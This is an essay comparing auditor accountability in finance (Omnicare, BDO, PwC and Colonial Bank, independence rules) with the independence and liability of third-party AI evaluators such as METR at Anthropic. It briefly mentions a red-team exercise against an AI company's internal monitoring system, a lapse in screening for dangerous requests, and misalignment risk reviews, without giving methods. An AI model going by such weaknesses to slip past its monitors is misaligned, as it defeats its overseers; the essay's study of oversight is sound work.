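The US Supreme Court considered the sincerity and basis of stated opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in documents for a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The US government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought shares also sued, but they did not claim that Omnicare's managers had lied about their beliefs.

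The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can still contain a false statement of fact. For example, a company makes one if it says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because of its patented technology, when it has no such technology.

An opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company looked into the question properly, so they could be misled if it never asked a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, it could leave out one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the practice.

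*Omnicare* concerns share offerings, but its reasoning is useful for AI evaluations. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk from misalignment to be low, and they disclosed at the top of their review that they had read only Anthropic's internal report. Without that disclosure, many readers would have assumed that METR had examined the underlying evidence.

The decision applies more directly to what developers tell investors. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met its acceleration threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, investors would have a weak claim if their only complaint were that the acceleration never came, but a stronger one if Anthropic had made no serious forecast.

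### BDO's audit of AmTrust

The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, applied *Omnicare* to auditors in *Querub v. Moore Stephens Hong Kong* (2016). It treated audit reports as opinions because they involve considerable subjective judgment. Investors who sue an auditor over a share offering therefore have to show more than errors in the accounts.

The same court later had to decide how much an auditor's statement about its own work matters. BDO had reported that it followed PCAOB standards when it audited the 2013 accounts of AmTrust, an insurer that later restated several years of accounts. In 2018, the SEC found that BDO issued the report before its audit team had finished its work, and that staff had signed off on blank or incomplete work papers. Investors sued BDO for fraud.

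In August 2023, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim against BDO because it considered the statement about standards too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Nearly every audit report contains that statement in similar wording, so the ruling would have made it almost worthless in court. The court reconsidered and held in late 2024 that the statement could matter to investors, who would want to know if an auditor had not done the audit properly. This let the claim go ahead but did not establish that BDO was liable.

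An auditor's opinion that a company's accounts are fair is hard to prove false, but investigators can more easily test the auditor's claim to have followed auditing standards by comparing it with the audit file. AI evaluators can't make a similar claim because they have no accepted standards. They can still make specific statements about their work, such as "two people read every transcript the monitor flagged," and accept responsibility if those statements are false.

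### PwC and Colonial Bank

Colonial Bank, based in Alabama, failed in August 2009. For years, the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker had sold it mortgages that were worthless, did not exist or already belonged to someone else. Some Colonial employees helped hide this. US prosecutors described the scheme as a $2.9 billion fraud.

PwC had audited Colonial's parent company throughout and given its accounts favorable opinions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over the failed bank, sued PwC for negligence. PwC answered that the bank's employees had deliberately deceived it.

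In December 2017, Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled that PwC had been negligent because it had not designed its audits to detect fraud, which the standards required it to do, and had not done enough to check that the mortgages behind Colonial's assets existed. In 2018, she ordered PwC to pay $625 million. The two sides settled for $335 million the following year.

The case turned on whether mortgages existed, which can be checked without the kind of judgment needed to decide what they are worth. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening for dangerous requests was similar, because someone could have checked whether the software was running. An evaluator that vouched for such a safeguard without checking that it was running would have a poor defense, even if the developer had misled it.

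### The judgment framework of 2008

Companies and auditors have long complained that regulators second-guess reasonable judgments. In response, an SEC advisory committee led by Robert Pozen, an investment executive, recommended in 2008 that the SEC publish a policy on how it evaluates accounting judgments, and that the PCAOB do the same for auditing judgments.

Under the proposal, regulators would consider whether the people making a judgment had:

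- analyzed the purpose of the transaction and the facts available at the time
- compared reasonable alternatives and explained their choice
- used reliable data and assumptions
- treated similar transactions consistently
- spent enough time and effort on the decision

They would also look for good faith and for a record made when the decision was taken.

The committee considered a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for anyone who followed the steps. Critics objected that a company could choose the answer it wanted and then write a memo covering every item on the list. The committee's final proposal offered no automatic protection, and regulators could still reject a well-documented judgment as unreasonable. The SEC never adopted the proposal.

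The critics had a point, since audit firms' experience with checklists shows how easily people work backward from a conclusion they have already reached. But if a regulator gives no credit for good process, auditors have little reason to record doubts that a plaintiff's lawyer may later quote. The committee's compromise gives them some credit without treating the memo as a full defense.

### What independence rules forbid

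The SEC requires auditors to look impartial to a well-informed investor, and it also bans particular arrangements. An audit firm can't own shares in its client, keep the client's books, value assets that it will then audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The partner in charge must leave the engagement after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor and sets its fee.

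Close personal relationships between auditors and clients can also break independence rules. In 2016, EY paid $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases over such relationships. In one, a partner and a client's chief financial officer had run up more than $100,000 in travel and entertainment expenses. In the other, an auditor had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

European Union rules go further, generally requiring large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. They also limit what an auditor can earn from the same client for other services.

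None of these rules changes the fact that the client pays. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors were given ambiguous accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to accept its accounting, although nobody had paid them. An auditor can have this kind of bias without being dishonest, and so can still pass *Omnicare*'s test of sincere belief.

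Studies of real fees have less clear results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to show signs of managing their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that higher fees made auditors less willing to issue going-concern warnings.

The evidence on long relationships is also mixed. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that accounting fraud was more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase after many years. A new auditor knows less about the business, which is a drawback of forced changes. But Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian audit partners who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to issue going-concern warnings. Changing the partner while keeping the firm seems a sensible compromise.

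The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

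These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the payment method. The recheck probably mattered a lot, and it is the hardest part to copy in AI, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector can measure smoke again.

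### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access." The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives them equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. It also encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

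| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a US public company |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No money; free tokens | A fee from the company, set by independent directors |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | The company must file the auditor's report |
| Disputed redactions | Anthropic decides; METR can say publicly whether it agrees | Does not arise for the opinion itself |
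| Ending the relationship | No law requires Anthropic to keep an evaluator | The company must hire another auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one |
| Outside oversight | None | PCAOB inspections and discipline |

Redactions are supposed to fall into narrow categories set in advance. Сизов's examples are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. But METR said in its November study of research acceleration that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information," which is much broader. METR began that study in August, two months before the announcement, so it may have worked under older terms. The next report should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

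Anthropic's criteria for independence leave room for commercial ties. It named Accenture as an evaluator after the two companies had announced a business partnership in December 2025, which included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could pass a test that only asks whether an evaluator is dependent. A financial auditor with a similar partnership would probably break the SEC's ban on business relationships with clients.

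Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

### The case against METR as a check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a post published in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms.

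Gyges first cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants, METR itself would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a fraction of METR's employees evaluate models. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that Gyges believes are worth millions of dollars.

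The argument about donations is more indirect. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded both the organization that METR split off from and a RAND Corporation program that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

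Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. This may be the most serious of the problems, though Gyges ranks it as the least, because METR could replace a donor or an office but not its access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

### METR's replies and its own disclosures

METR has not published a point-by-point answer, but its policies address some of the criticism. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. But it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free tokens in the November study mostly for data analysis.

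METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. If the RAND grant was part of that total, it made up about 14%, so METR is less likely to depend on that one source.

METR's small size limits what it can supervise, but it can still do some useful investigations. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Six people could do a lot of such work at Anthropic, though they could not watch thousands of employees and millions of model runs.

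METR also has a record of criticizing the companies that give it access. It called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate and publicly disagreed with the company over the acceleration threshold. This record is evidence of independence, but, as with an auditor's published reports, readers can't see any criticisms that were softened or dropped.

In its May 2026 report on AI agents inside four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for strong relationships with developers had affected the pilot's design, such as the option to leave silently, and smaller judgment calls, such as which redactions to contest. It said the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability," but stood by its conclusions.

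The companies could not approve the final report, although some had been able to under earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. A commenter on METR's summary thought the central problem was that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Access can influence an evaluator much as fees influence an auditor, even if the evaluator refuses payment. An evaluator that criticizes one developer too harshly may lose access to that developer's next model, and other developers may hesitate to invite it.

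In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It did that early work under confidentiality agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. The October terms are an improvement, because they let METR publish and say when it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

Cotra's proposed transparency about evidence would make friendships and funding matter less, though Cotra was not replying to Gyges. Transparency helps less when the developer redacts most of the key evidence.

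Legal powers would help, but they don't guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues. After the Fed dismissed her in 2012, she alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings. In her recordings, which journalists published in 2014, some staff seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. These examiners had legal authority and government salaries, but they worked beside the people they supervised.

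One rule from financial auditing would be easy to copy. A US public company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over accounting or the audit. The old auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's description. A similar rule for AI developers would make evaluator departures public and discourage developers from dropping a critical evaluator.

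### Audit firms that want rules

Commercial auditors want formal rules too. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who may conduct them and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

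Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later evaluates them. A financial auditor would not be allowed to do this, but the accord doesn't forbid it. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She also wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation.

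Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another compliance firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, he says that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business," and wants accreditation bodies to supervise the auditors.

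Both firms would gain from such rules, since Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance and A-LIGN sells audits and certifications. Accreditation could exclude bad auditors, but it could also exclude small research groups that can test models well and have no compliance department. The firms are still right that the accord leaves independence undefined. Regulators could adopt their disclosure rules immediately and take more time to decide who should qualify.

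Accreditation bodies also have this payment problem, because they usually charge the firms they accredit. The PCAOB instead charges public companies and broker-dealers a mandatory fee, so an audit firm can't take its business to a more lenient inspector.

### The legal routes

Lawmakers have begun to write duties for AI developers, but most of these laws say little about the evaluators themselves.

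| Route | Outside evaluation | Liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories commit to it for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Published July 2025; the Act's enforcement powers start August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but developers must disclose how they use it | Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
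| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Licensed private verifiers, as in California's SB 813 | Optional; developers seek certification | Certified developers would gain protection in some injury lawsuits | Proposed in 2025; did not pass that year |

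The European code is the only one of the four that commits developers to outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI harms in 2025.

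California's SB 53 comes closest to *Omnicare*. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely calls a risk "low" would therefore not break this rule if it had a reasonable basis for saying so. The rule applies to the developer's statements, so it would not directly punish an evaluator for a careless endorsement. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

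Under SB 813, California's attorney general would have licensed private organizations to certify AI developers. If a certified model later injured someone, the certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in court. Supporters hoped this protection would encourage developers to accept stricter oversight than the law could impose, and that the organizations would update their standards faster than legislators could.

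This would also recreate the main problem with auditors' fees. A certificate that protects a company from lawsuits is worth a lot of money, so developers would look for the verifier most likely to grant one. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it might not discover the leniency until after an accident. Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would be a better safeguard. The protection should also end if the developer hid evidence or changed the model significantly after certification.

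None of these routes settles when an evaluator has to pay for a mistake. Fathom describes evaluators' liability as almost entirely unresolved and says the uncertainty discourages people from entering the field. Two of the practitioners it interviewed want specialized insurance or legal protection.

People harmed by an AI model might also struggle to sue its evaluator. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable to everyone who might read their report for ordinary negligence. Many US states have since allowed claims by some readers other than the client, but usually not by the general public. In the Colonial case, the government could sue PwC in the bank's place because it had taken over the bank that hired PwC. Someone injured in a cyberattack would have no such connection to the evaluator.

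### Better judgment or safer wording

Research suggests that liability changes what auditors write. In 1995, Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that, after this change, auditors were less likely to have issued a going-concern warning before a company went bankrupt. Kaplan and Williams (2013) found that issuing these warnings reduced auditors' risk of being sued.

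A more cautious auditor also raises more false alarms, so an increase in warnings doesn't by itself show better judgment. Lennox and Li (2012) found no drop in audit quality after British audit firms adopted a legal form that protects partners' personal wealth. Reputation and regulators may have kept the auditors careful, or personal liability may never have mattered much.

The design of a liability rule matters. Suppose an AI evaluator must pay $100 million if its "low risk" rating is wrong and a disaster follows, and the chance of this is 2%. Its expected cost is $2 million. Spending another $500,000 on testing would halve that chance and reduce the expected cost to $1.5 million, including the testing, so the testing is worthwhile.

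If the evaluator could avoid liability by writing "we cannot rule out serious harm," it would add that sentence and skip the tests. But if the court ignored the sentence and asked only whether the evaluator had done the tests that a competent one would do, skipping them would again cost $2 million on average, while doing them would cost $500,000 and remove the liability. Making evaluators liable for poor work can therefore improve their evaluations, whereas they may respond to liability for bad outcomes only by changing the wording.

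A court can apply such a rule only if it knows what counts as competent work. In Colonial's case, Judge Rothstein could compare PwC's work with published auditing standards. Without equivalent standards, an AI evaluator would face expert witnesses who disagree about the right token budget, and a jury that already knows a disaster occurred. Evaluators would then have good reason to hedge every conclusion or avoid the most dangerous models.

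Liability also can't deter an evaluator from risking damages larger than it could pay. The $71 million that METR raised is about a fifth of what PwC paid over Colonial, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than a failed bank. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation. It would also give insurers a reason to check an evaluator's methods before anything went wrong, although they too have almost no past catastrophes to base their prices on.

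Lawmakers could start with duties that don't depend on predicting a catastrophe. They could penalize evaluators for lying about the tests they ran, hiding a conflict of interest or destroying records. An evaluator that met those duties would still have to defend its opinion in public, but it would not have to pay damages just because the opinion turned out to be wrong.
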